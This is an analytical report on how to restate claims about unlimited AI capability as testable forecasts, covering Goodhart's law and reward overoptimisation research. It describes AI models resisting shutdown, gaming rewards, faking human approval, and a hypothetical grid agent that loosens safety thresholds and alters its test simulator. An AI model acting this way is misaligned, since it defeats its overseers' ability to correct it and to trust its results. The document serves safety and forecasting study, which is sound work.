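# Turning Claims about Unlimited AI Capability into Testable Forecasts

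## What claims about unlimited AI say, and what a forecasting question needs

Much of the research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of arguments about machines that nobody has built. Some writers specify how capable the imagined machine is, while others assume it is as capable as their argument requires. Kovarik (2024), for instance, asks what features a model must have before anyone can use it to judge the case for extinction from AI, and avoids predicting future capabilities by considering agents "by assumption capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation". Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a reference wiki entry on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend), discusses "sufficiently advanced" AI and deliberately keeps the term "advanced" informal. It also describes a superintelligence as strictly better than every human at every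 cognitive problem.

In this report, a limit claim is a statement about what happens when an AI's capability or optimisation is as great as you like, with no level named. The word "limit" comes from mathematics, where it means the value that one quantity approaches as another grows without end. Yudkowsky uses the word in nearly the same way in *Superintelligent*, which treats a hypothetical superintelligence as either the product of runaway self-improvement or "a limit state approached by a long period of progress".

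Nobody can score limit claims as stated. A forecaster who hears that a sufficiently advanced AI will escape human control cannot tell whether the systems of 2026 are evidence for this, against it, or neither. Someone must first write a restatement that specifies something observable, a level, and usually a date. A few risk arguments already specify the level. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) predicts that AI systems capable of large-scale scientific research will pursue unwanted goals, with catastrophic results. People who disagree about that conclusion could at least agree on whether a given system does research of that kind.

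### Optimisers, flawed goals and instrumental convergence

An optimiser is a system that searches for actions that score highly on some goal. A navigation program that compares routes and picks the fastest is a small example. An optimiser doesn't need feelings or wishes, and its search can be narrow or very wide.

A goal given to an AI is misspecified if it differs from what the designers want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to score well by putting a bucket over its head, and it stopped watering.

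Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Money helps with most human projects. For a machine, computing power and continuing to run help with most goals. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation, which Thorstad uses, certain instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

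Thorstad objects to the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others to gain power. Thorstad, for example, would find the money useful but would not rob a bank to get it. An argument that ends in catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. These three claims share a name but differ greatly in strength, and a forecaster who tests only the weakest is testing something that hardly anyone disputes.

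A typical limit claim, which combines the three ideas, is that a sufficiently powerful optimiser with a misspecified goal will take control from people, because control is useful for nearly any goal and people might otherwise correct the goal.

### Why theorists start from unlimited ability

In unbounded analysis, theorists reason about machines that could not exist. They work out what a program would do, or how to solve a problem, with as much computing power as they like, and worry about real computers afterwards. They justify this by arguing that someone who cannot describe a solution even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand the problem, and will certainly not solve it on a real machine.

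Chess is the standard example. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. It lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. (Every game ends because a rule of chess declares a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.) It marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards to find the best move in the current position, taking the best available result for itself at its own turns and the worst at its opponent's.

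Shannon also estimated the computation required. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and forty such pairs of moves give $10^{120}$. Shannon wrote that a machine examining a million variations a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move; the division actually gives about $3 \times 10^{106}$. He therefore lowered the target to a "skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player". The program would look a few moves ahead and then score the position, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for mobility and weak pawns.

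In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programmers had needed faster hardware and new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Shannon's argument about perfect play was sound, but it could not help anyone predict whether a machine would beat the champion by 1960 or by 2060.

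Shannon pointed out that Edgar Allan Poe made the opposite mistake in an essay on a touring chess automaton. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so when the automaton lost some games, he concluded that it must conceal a human player. It did, but his reasoning was bad, because a real machine can fall far short of the ideal one. Likewise, an AI can be dangerous without having anything close to unlimited ability.

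AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is AI theory's counterpart to exhaustive search, and no computer can run it. The rules of chess are fixed and finite, so Shannon could establish the result about perfect play by reasoning alone. The analogy with chess is weak here because nobody has comparable rules for an AI acting among companies, governments and armies, and nobody can run the imagined system to find errors in the reasoning.

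Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence would have limits but replies that limits can be very high. A supernova is only finitely hot, but a flame-retardant suit is no use inside one. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers "weak" from "limited", though it leaves open where the limits are. Yudkowsky also concedes that many or most alignment problems should appear at some point short of superintelligence, and urges writers to name the specific property behind each problem, because assuming full superintelligence is "usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary". So a leading author of limit claims comes close to asking for them to be restated.

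### Why no observation can refute a limit claim

The simplest limit claims have the form "there is some level of capability at which X happens". The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that universal laws pass this test. The law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it.

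A purely existential statement, such as "there is a white raven" with no place or time attached, can be proved by a single example. No number of black ravens can disprove it, because nobody can search everywhere and for all time. The limit claim has the same form, except that the search is over levels of capability instead of space. However many systems turn out to be safe, a stronger one might still do X.

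The point still holds when the claim is stated more exactly. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that an AI of capability $c$, with a misspecified goal, brings about X. A strong limit claim is that $p(c) \to 1$ as $c \to \infty$, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a level $c^*$ such that $p(c) > 1 - \varepsilon$ whenever $c > c^*$. No finite run of safe systems, at levels $c_1, \dots, c_n$, would refute this, because $c^*$ may be higher than all of them. One disaster wouldn't prove it either, since the cause might be peculiar to one design, and the claim covers every level above $c^*$. The limit claim is therefore harder to test than the claim that a white raven exists, which one sighting would prove. A restatement has to supply a value for $c^*$, or at least a range.

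The opposite claim, that no AI will do X however capable it becomes, can be refuted, but only by an AI that does X. This makes the optimist's hypothesis the more scientific one by Popper's criterion of falsifiability. But if X is the end of human civilisation, nobody should want to see it refuted.

None of this makes limit claims false or useless. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's charge that arguments for existential risk from AI are unfalsifiable speculation. The logical point here is much weaker, since Popper thought that unscientific theories could be enlightening. He also saw how an existential claim can become testable. For years the statement "there is an element with atomic number 72" gave chemists no guidance, and their searches failed. Then Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of the element's properties, and chemists found it and named it hafnium.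 The same claim had become testable because Bohr connected it to a theory specific enough to guide the search, and a wrong prediction would have counted against that theory.

### What a forecasting question needs

A forecasting question needs an observable event, a level that the event must reach, a date by which it must happen, and a judge or source that settles the answer. The resolution criteria are the written rules the judge uses to decide whether the answer is yes or no. Without a date, a prediction that something will happen can never be proved false, because it could still happen later. For example, "a machine will beat the world chess champion" has no deadline, but adding "in a match before 1 January 2000" would have made it false if Kasparov and every later champion had avoided such a defeat until then. Similarly, a stated level sets how much capability is required. Philip Tetlock,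 who studies forecasting, recommends testing a question by imagining whether a clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what you meant.

Few draft forecasting questions would pass careful checks. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write questions. The models first draft "proto-questions", whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose to resolve. A second stage adds precise criteria, and further models check the results for ambiguity, quality and whether they can be resolved. Of 14,073 refined questions, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. An expert reviewed a random 100 of those and judged that three had no valid answer because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the sources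 named in the other two questions did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the remaining questions have no valid answer, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose questions people write. The system's questions ran for three months at most. Questions about AI capability often run for years and rely on tests that their makers may revise or abandon, so a larger share of them probably have no valid answer.

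Ambiguity is the most familiar fault in forecasting questions. The answer to "Will there be artificial general intelligence by 2030?" depends on how the term is defined. Underspecification is harder to see in advance, because every word may be clear and the rules may still not cover a case that arises. For example, a question might resolve yes if a journal article finds that software transcribes speech more accurately than people do. If an article then finds that the software is better on recordings of office meetings but worse on everything else, the judge has no rule for deciding how the question resolves.

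A question can be clear and still drift from what its author meant. A forecaster worried about war might ask whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone, and a fatal accident in which a naval vessel hits a fishing boat would resolve the question as yes. The threshold can also be set at the wrong level. If a machine must be able to do "all jobs", one unusual occupation can keep the answer at no for decades. Or the outcome may depend on something irrelevant. For example, whether a program masters a neglected video game depends mostly on whether any competent team decides to try.

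Claims about the limits of AI were not written as forecasts, so the main danger is that their meaning will drift when they are turned into forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends extracting testable predictions even from philosophical arguments, and warns against strengthening a disliked argument or weakening a favoured one in the process. The extracted prediction is often weaker than the argument seemed. For example, the paper discusses Bruce Edmonds's proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing that anyone expected to observe, even though it seems to rule out superhuman AI.

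People can also change what a term means after the event. Shannon predicted that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Anyone who wants to learn from the outcome has to choose one of those responses in writing beforehand.

### Three checks on a restatement

A well-drafted question can still be useless for testing the argument that prompted it. Its writer can check whether a yes would establish the premise the argument needs, whether a no would refute it, and whether the answer will come before the outcome at issue.

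One claim is that a sufficiently advanced AI will resist shutdown. Arbital attributes this behaviour to two abilities. The AI must know that it is a computer program with an off-switch, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if someone uses the switch. It must also be able to plan backwards from goals to actions across many domains. The claim could be restated as a forecasting question about a specific test. During 2028, an evaluator chosen in advance gives each of five specified models a long task, announces partway through that the operators are about to switch the model off, and instructs it to let them. Will at least three of the five models block the shutdown in more than a tenth of 1,000 runs?

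A yes would show that the behaviour occurs, but the argument depends on why. Perhaps training rewarded these models for finishing tasks, and they continue from something like habit, which developers could train away. The premise requires resistance that arises from almost any goal and becomes more effective as planning improves. To come closer to testing this, the evaluator would have to vary the goals widely and compare weaker models with stronger ones.

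If the answer is no, a believer in the limit claim can reply that the five models were not advanced enough. Forecasters can address this by testing separately for Arbital's two abilities and counting only models that have both. A no would then be evidence against the specific claim that those abilities suffice, but not against the general claim about "sufficiently advanced" AI, because its defenders can always say that a third ability is needed. Even against the specific claim, a no would not be conclusive, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only until the test ends.

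Both checks can be stated as conditional probabilities, where $H$ is the premise and $Y$ is a yes. A yes is strong evidence for $H$ only if $P(Y \mid \text{not } H)$ is small, but this probability is large because a yes can also come from trained habit. A no is strong evidence against $H$ only if $P(Y \mid H)$ is close to 1, but models can fall short of the threshold or recognize the test even when $H$ is true, which lowers this probability.

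The question does well on timing, because a blocked shutdown in a laboratory need not harm anyone and leaves time to act. A question about human extinction fails this check however carefully someone words it, since nobody would be left to judge the outcome. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore divide the route to catastrophe into steps: a hazardous process, real-world effects, spread, failed intervention, and a collapse from which people cannot recover. They look for quantities that researchers can measure along the way, and add that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route. The shutdown test concerns an early step, so even a clear yes would not show whether the resistance could spread beyond the laboratory, defeat human attempts to stop it, or do permanent damage.

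## The claim that any flawed goal becomes fatal under enough optimisation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, as Majka and El-Mhamdi recount in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). It is now called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure no longer measures well once people start aiming at it. For instance, a hospital that earns a bonus for short emergency department waits can shorten them on paper by keeping patients in ambulances outside.

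In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether it is true. "Virtually" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of switching itself off at once, which would leave an AI nothing further to pursue, or a goal that captured human values perfectly, which would have no flaw to exploit.

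### Three versions of the claim

Let $G$ be a goal (leaving out the exceptions) and $O$ an amount of optimisation. Write $E(G,O)$ for "pursuing $G$ with $O$ or more optimisation kills everyone". The weak version of the law is that every goal has some fatal amount:

$$\forall G\ \exists O:\ E(G,O)$$

The uniform version swaps the quantifiers, so that a single amount is fatal for every goal:

$$\exists O\ \forall G:\ E(G,O)$$

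This is like the difference between "every lock has a key" and "one key opens every lock". A quantitative version describes how the result depends on both the goal and the amount of optimisation. It might give the smallest amount of optimisation that is fatal for each goal, $O^*(G)$, or the amount at which more optimisation stops helping. The table gives invented numbers for three goals, in arbitrary units of optimisation.

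| How well the designers specified the goal | More optimisation stops helping at | Worse than having no AI from | Everyone dies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastily | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Carefully | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| Painstakingly | 800 | 950 | 1,000 |

The weak version holds here because every row has a number in the last column. The uniform version also holds, since 1,000 units are fatal whichever goal the AI has. With a finite list of goals, the weak version always implies the uniform one, because the largest threshold on the list is fatal for every goal. The weak version can hold without the uniform one only if the list is infinite. For example, if each further year of work on the goal doubled the fatal amount, every goal would still have a fatal amount, but no single amount would be fatal for all of them.

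For anyone deciding what to build, the thresholds matter more than the order of the quantifiers. Suppose the strongest AI that anyone can build reaches 300 units. The hasty goal then kills everyone and the other two do not, even though the weak and uniform versions of the claim are both true. The thresholds also determine how much warning people get. With the careful goal, things go visibly wrong at 100 units and become fatal at 400, which leaves plenty of room to stop. With the painstaking goal, the trouble starts at 950 and is fatal at 1,000.

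Kovarik and colleagues intend the weak version as a conservative claim that someone sceptical of AI risk could accept. It could be true even if AI posed no real danger. The fatal amounts of optimisation may be out of reach in practice, or people may give AIs goals that do not call for unlimited pursuit, such as following a rule or acting as a virtuous person would. Or designers may correct the goal each time a fault appears, and this may be enough to avoid the danger.

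Kovarik and colleagues object that repeated correction can itself become a target for optimisation. An AI that learns continually from human feedback is in effect maximising long-run human approval, which is also a flawed goal. But like the original claim, this objection lacks a threshold, in this case the amount of optimisation at which faking approval becomes easier than earning it.

### The argument and the models that could test it

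Kovarik and colleagues set out a representative argument for the weak version, with four premises:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to pin down in physical terms. An AI that maximises the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles.
2. Unless something constrains it, an AI with a misspecified goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
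3. Disruption taken to the extreme kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object long before that point, which gives the AI a reason to remove them.
4. Restrictions on the AI's actions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers too many ways round them.

The words "extreme" in premise 3 and "sufficiently powerful" in premise 4 bring unlimited capability into the argument. Premise 1 specifies no level of capability, so researchers can look for evidence on it in existing systems.

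Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a formal model would need to test this argument, and explain their method with a rocket example. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's claim, however accurate it is otherwise. Likewise, a model cannot test the argument about AI if it leaves out what the argument's premises describe.

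A model must not have human concepts built in. If the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty in premise 1. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle nearly everything, which excludes virtual meeting rooms with fixed furniture. Some outcomes must represent human extinction, which crashing the boat in the racing game *Coast Runners* does not. The model must also contain something that could make restrictions fail, such as other agents who respond flexibly to what the AI does.

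The model must also meet two conditions, whatever the argument. First, whoever chose it must have tried to make it resemble what is being studied. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of chess but a bad model of war between medieval kingdoms. Second, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this second condition, but the real world doesn't, and neither would a perfect simulation of it. A model that fails only the second condition can still be used for experiments, but not for rigorous proofs.

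### Is the question invisible to science?

Each of these conditions makes a model more complicated and therefore harder to prove anything about, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model meets all of them. The alternative is to experiment, but that may require building ever more powerful AI, which might itself be dangerous. If neither approach is workable, they conclude, existing scientific methods might be unable to detect a risk of extinction from AI, even if the risk is real.

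A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is a good test of this suspicion. In the paper's model, a designer has true preferences $r^*$ over outcomes. The AI receives an imperfect substitute $\hat r$, learns how its environment works, and chooses the plan that scores highest on $\hat r$. The paper compares an AI that acts at random with a highly capable AI whose goal is unrelated to the designer's. The first is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is far worse, because it rearranges the world to suit its goal. A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the values of these two outcomes.

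Under their assumptions, the AI can stay above the threshold only if $\hat r$ carries at least this much information about $r^*$, in bits:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The distributions in this case are those of two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$. In the paper's simplest example, $q$ is the share of outcomes that are safe. The quantity $p$ is the best chance a capable AI has of bringing about any particular outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the safe outcome the designer describes may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to describe roughly $1/p$ fallbacks.

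Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that there might be millions or billions of fallbacks, which would require more information than any designer could supply. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits in a full description. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$, there are a billion fallbacks, and only one outcome in $10^{100}$ is safe, the bound is about 165 billion bits, or 21 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Safe outcomes may be much rarer, since almost any random arrangement of matter is useless to people, and the bound is only a minimum. Still, the conclusion depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has estimated.

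The theorem also assumes that people value each outcome independently of all the others, so an AI that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value, and argue that the number of fallbacks stays just as large. But they assume that if one outcome in a group is attainable, all of them are. That seems wrong for most things people care about. Keeping the lights on, for example, is much easier than bringing about one exact history of the electricity grid.

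The theorem formalises premise 1 but assumes most of premises 2 and 3. Its outcomes are only labels, so it doesn't represent people who could die or anything an AI could dismantle, and it assumes that there is a gap between random action and a capable AI with the wrong goal. It therefore fails some of the conditions for an informative model, and Kovarik and colleagues may well be right that no tractable model meets them all. Even so, the question can still be studied, because researchers can examine the premises separately, as Kovarik and colleagues allow, and a model of premise 1 is informative about that premise.

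Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information $\hat r$ carries, there is some choice of $\hat r$ and some limited amount of optimisation that does better than the best uninformed behaviour, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. This is encouraging, but it again shows only that a suitable amount exists, without giving its value. The theory also covers only goals that the designer fixes in advance, so it doesn't settle what happens under continual correction.

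### Measuring optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both the amount of optimisation and its results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then optimise a language model to score highly on those predictions. Past some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

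Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by how far it moves the language model from where it started. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of answer $x$ and $\pi(x)$ the probability afterwards, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that stops giving half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has moved $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

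The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling: the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. If $u$ is an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the chosen answer has density $nu^{n-1}$ instead of 1. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n=60{,}000$.

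Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement, and used its choices to train smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ for the gain in gold reward, they fitted one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself by trial and error:

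$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, and it predicted the results well. This was a forecast about over-optimisation that the new data could have refuted.

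The formulas give the first two thresholds in the toy table. For best-of-$n$, gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is four times as many nats. If the peak came at $n=1{,}000$, returning to the starting level would take about 50 billion answers to a single question. With this method, the harmful range may therefore exist but be out of reach, which is the sceptic's first reason for accepting the weak version without alarm. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. Its gold reward returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the nats of the peak, but continued training can move a model far from where it started.

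As expected, larger proxies, which are better goals, had a smaller $\beta$, so gold reward declined later and more slowly. But a larger language model did not over-optimise sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak gold reward at almost the same divergence, which suggests that a model's capability and how far it has been optimised are separate quantities. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two model sizes.

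The uniform version of the claim, that one amount of optimisation is fatal for every goal, requires a common scale for optimisation, and KL divergence isn't one. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform the model's behaviour.

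Gao and colleagues also estimated what repeated correction might achieve. If developers retrain the reward model at $k$ equal stages, the predicted gain rises by $\beta d\log k$ and peaks at $k$ times the original $d$. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage, and it must fail for large enough $k$.

### What later experiments added

The decline after the peak also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fits these methods well too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that optimisation pushes models towards whatever their evaluator cannot detect, and that this may connect over-optimisation to broader misalignment.

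Whether the decline is inevitable depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise and then a fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-$n$, and offers a way to find the stopping point. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample to the claim that every error causes a decline. If a proxy adds the same constant to every score, it still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the answer it scores highest does no harm.

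The most useful addition for forecasting concerns the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for their smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly separates the two, although their larger proxies favour the square root.

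If the law holds, $K$ should grow only as fast as $\log M$, so to double the optimisation that a goal can safely withstand, developers must roughly square the amount of feedback. This is a quantitative version of Goodhart's law, relating the quality of the goal to how much optimisation it can withstand. But Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, not the fall beyond it, so their fit predicts when to stop optimising but not how bad it would be to continue.

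### Why rare, extreme errors matter

Suppose a company hires whoever scores highest on a test. If the scores contain only ordinary measurement error, the top scorer will usually be good. But if one applicant in a thousand has found a way to score a million points, then the more people the company tests, the more certain it is that the top scorer will be a cheat.

Statisticians call the second case a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t>0$, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful.

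Let the proxy reward be $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. If both follow independent bell curves centred on zero, then

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u$$

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value, and more optimisation always helps. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed, true value can grow without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher $U$ brings the expected true value back to where it started. In the hiring example, the cheats who get hired are of average ability. The optimisation achieves nothing, which is a milder outcome than "catastrophic" suggests.

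True value falls further if candidates with low true value tend to have larger errors in their proxy scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed such a case with a heavy-tailed error. As the proxy threshold $m$ rises, expected true value shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. With $b=3$, doubling the threshold cuts expected true value to a quarter, and in the limit it reaches its minimum. Surprisingly, the decline is faster when the heavy tail is lighter. They also showed that when value and error follow a joint bell curve and value varies more than error, optimisation continues to help even if the two are correlated.

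Heavy tails also undermine KL divergence as a safeguard. If a model gives answers with an enormous score $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time, its average score rises by about $c$. In a heavy-tailed distribution such answers were not very rare to begin with, so the KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost indistinguishable from the original. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that little optimisation has taken place.

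In tests of two reward models, rewards were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This should reassure developers only a little, because Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which cannot happen if value and error are independent and follow bell curves. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

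### From a falling reward to extinction

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted fall without limit as optimisation increases, but they describe a score for written answers, where the worst outcome is something like a very bad summary. To connect this result with extinction, we would need to know how bad an outcome a low score represents, and the curves measure reward only relative to the model's original answers.

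Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

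When a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is just below the baseline, so $\eta$ is close to 0. In a toy world of 48 by 48 squares, where people gradually move towards a square they like, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI that achieved 3.9 would have destroyed half of what people stood to gain. In the building game Minecraft, a random arrangement of blocks contains no city, so reaching the orthogonal value means losing everything the players have built. A malicious AI would produce an even worse outcome by building the city the players most hate.

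On this scale, a model that has passed its peak may still be well above the baseline, and so better than no AI. How far it can fall depends on what it controls. In their earlier paper, the same researchers imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator meant to test its code. This flaw in the goal is as ordinary as a preference for long answers, but it could cause a catastrophic blackout.

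A forecaster could restate the law for a simulated grid of this kind. The forecaster would use runs with little optimisation to predict how much optimisation makes the grid worse than it was under human operators, and how much brings $\eta$ to one half. Accurate predictions would support premise 1, and if the agent also dismantled protections to reach its score, the result would support parts of premises 2 and 4. The test would not establish premise 3, because people survive blackouts. Nor would it establish that an AI could overpower humanity, which Joseph Carlsmith treats as a separate step in his argument about power-seeking AI. Inaccurate predictions would refute the forecaster's numbers but not the weak version of the law.

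The simulation harms nobody, so it could be run early enough for the answer to be useful. Extrapolating from the results is harder. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. By 2026, researchers had reported coding agents that rewrote the tests meant to check their work. A forecaster should therefore include agents that can tamper with their own evaluation when fitting the curve, since a smooth trend among weaker agents may not continue once agents are capable enough to be dangerous.

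## Superintelligence defined by comparison with people

A limit claim about "arbitrarily capable" AI needs a scale that can rank a chess program against a person, or a person against a machine that nobody has built. KL divergence cannot do this because it measures how far optimisation has moved one model from its starting point. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very general scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the definition into a number.

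### The Legg-Hutter score

In their framework, an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but it might be zero or two if they are biased, in which case an intelligent player would eventually notice and switch.

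The Legg-Hutter score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

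Legg and Hutter need weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best one. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

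Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays only chess and fails at even the simplest other games. A crude program that remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. That seems right for a measure of generality, but the weights cause a problem when comparing machines with people. If describing any real job takes at least 1,000 bits, an agent could fail at a million such jobs and lose less than $10^{-295}$ of a point. Two agents could therefore have practically equal scores even if only one of them can run a factory.

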